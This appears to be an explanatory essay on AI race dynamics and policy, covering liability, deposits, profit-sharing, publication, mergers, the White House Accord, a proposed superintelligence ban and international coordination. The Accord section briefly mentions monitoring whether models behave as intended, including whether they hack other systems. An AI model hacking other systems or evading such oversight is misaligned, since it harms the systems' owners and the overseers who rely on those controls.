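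A court can't collect more than a company owns. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. If it caused a disaster that cost $14 trillion and paid out its full value, it would cover about a tenth of the damage. In practice it would pay less, because much of its value would probably vanish in the disaster.

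Liability should work better for smaller disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. That is less than 2% of OpenAI's reported valuation, but a valuation isn't cash, and $20 billion is two thirds of the minimum the company was reportedly trying to raise. Compulsory insurance would close the gap between the damages and a developer's available cash, and insurers could charge careless developers more, as they did with oil companies in Texas.

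*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that developers pay a deposit in advance, since a disaster might leave nobody to sue. A developer would lose the deposit for deploying a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. The paper concedes that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help.

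The deposit may not need to be as large as the paper implies. Under the paper's formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If releasing a system without a certificate always forfeited the deposit, a deposit of 40 would be enough in the example, because it equals the expected loss (20% of 200). The measure's effectiveness would then depend on how reliable the certificate is, and nobody yet knows how to certify that a highly capable system is safe.

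### Sharing the prize

A developer also has less reason to hurry if the loser gets part of the prize. One way to arrange this is a windfall clause, a binding promise to share exceptionally large profits. If the loser gets a share S and there is no liability, the developer deploys once

V ≥ I / ((1 − 2S)p)

In the same example, the loser would have to get 40% of the prize to raise the trigger to 62.5. If the loser gets 50%, coming first brings no advantage, so neither developer has a reason to deploy early just to beat the other.

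Sharing also works well in Gan's model. If the winner had to put half of its prize into a pot that all three developers split equally, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 49%, the same drop as in the earlier case where a head start mattered half as much.

Sharing most of their profits would also weaken companies' incentive to make better products, and they might stop competing on price as well. A winner might also refuse to pay. A court could force an ordinary company to share its revenue, but it might not be able to force a developer or country with the dominance some people expect from advanced AI.

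### Publishing findings and watching rivals

If every developer immediately published each discovery about making AI more capable, nobody could get ahead, so working faster would no longer improve a developer's chance of winning. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems and bring the danger closer for all of them. In Gan's model, a developer then weighs the whole danger against its own impatience, as it would under a common rule, and total research falls to the same low level.

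In practice, developers publish their research late, and even a short delay restores part of the incentive to race. If a developer published everything six months after discovering it and had a six-month lead over two rivals, its chance of winning would be 44% instead of 33%. Developers could also keep their most valuable research private.

The model also leaves out foreign rivals. A foreign company could read everything that American developers published, add its own secret discoveries and overtake them all. Sharing the findings only among domestic companies would help only if nobody leaked them. Publication could also give criminals dangerous knowledge, so a government might prefer that developers share only their safety findings, which would reduce the danger but not stop the race.

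Monitoring rivals' progress doesn't require anyone to reveal how their systems work. If inspectors can show that a rival is years from a dangerous system, the leader can spend longer on safety. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that a developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. *Racing to Ruin* also found that making detection faster can break an agreement until it is fast enough to support one. Monitoring is probably still worth having, because nobody can enforce a cap or a deposit without it, but it should be paired with a smaller prize for finishing first.

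### Fewer competitors

Developers would race less hard if there were fewer of them. In Gan's model, the chance of disaster is 53% with two developers and 75% with three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that mergers make society better off under some conditions.

In the earlier market where three firms charged 40, a merger that left two sellers would raise the price to 46.7, and buyers would lose about a fifth of their gain from buying. That might be worthwhile if the merger removed 22 points of catastrophic risk, but the price rise is far more certain than the fall in risk. The merger would also put a very powerful technology in fewer hands, and the two remaining developers would still race each other.

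A limit on speed would let all three companies survive, but rivals who agree on one may break antitrust law. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. An agreement to slow research looks easier to defend than a cap on compute, because slower research leaves more compute for serving today's customers, while a cap limits how much the companies can sell, much as a cartel would. The companies wouldn't need an agreement if a government imposed the limit.

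### The White House Accord

The main American measure so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
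- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development, told reporters the Accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

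The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from going faster. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change that incentive. The audits could still make AI safer by catching problems, although the model can't show how well they would work. Companies don't have to publish the results, so the audits may do little to reassure rivals.

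### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. It has not become law.

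*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Today's best systems already match people at many mental tasks, so there could be long arguments about whether the ban covers them.

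Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Dissolving a company can't cost its owners more than the company is worth, the same limit that weakens liability. But the people who make the decisions could go to prison, and both penalties would apply before any disaster had happened.

Sanders has also proposed a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). This would stop American computing capacity from growing, but developers could still build data centres abroad or move existing compute from customers to research.

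### Would the benefits of waiting be worth it?

Slower development would delay new medicines and any other benefits that better AI might bring. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* answers that society can recover from a delay but not from global ruin. That is only partly right, because the loss is permanent for people who die waiting for a cure.

By Gan's numbers, the racing speed would suit society only if each month of delay destroyed 8.3% of what it hoped to gain from AI, or nearly two thirds in a year. If the chance of disaster at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the figure would be 1.7% a month, or about 18% a year. Even that is a high rate of loss, though these figures are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves.

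### Cheating and better algorithms

Developers might evade a speed limit by hiding computing power, moving it abroad or disguising research as customer service. If everyone else obeys the limit, a secret advance is worth as much as in an open race. In the earlier example, each developer will be worth 1 and the winner gets a further 3. A secret six-month lead raises a developer's expected payoff from 2 to 2.32, leaving aside the added risk of disaster. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a fine of 0.64 is enough to deter cheating. If they catch only a tenth, the fine would have to be 3.2, more than the developer expects to be worth, so good inspection matters more than heavy fines.

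Better algorithms pose a different problem because they let developers do more with the compute they are allowed. Suppose new methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A cap set at one-eighth of the compute a dangerous system needs today would stop working after three years. Regulators could lower the cap or switch to testing what systems can do. A cap would also slow the search for better algorithms, since that search depends on experiments that need compute.

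A cap on AI scaling that failed after three years could still be valuable. In Gan's model, three more years of safety research reduce the danger at every later stage by about 95%, though safety research probably reduces danger less steadily than the model assumes.

### Countries outside the rule

If only American developers slowed down, foreign ones might overtake them, as some Bitcoin mining moved abroad after China banned it. How far a country can slow down alone depends largely on its lead. A country with a one-year lead could adopt something like the 12-month limit above and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind long before the limit had most of its effect.

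Export controls on chips could lengthen the lead, and the proposed ban would make both these controls and international agreements part of American policy. Other governments have reason to agree, since a disaster could reach them too. But they would want proof that American developers had slowed down, and would have to let others inspect their own developers.

After a summit with China in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, a news report that month. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke describes the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. An incident channel could help both governments learn about accidents sooner,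 but a common rule would also need an agreed limit and a way for each side to check the other's compliance.
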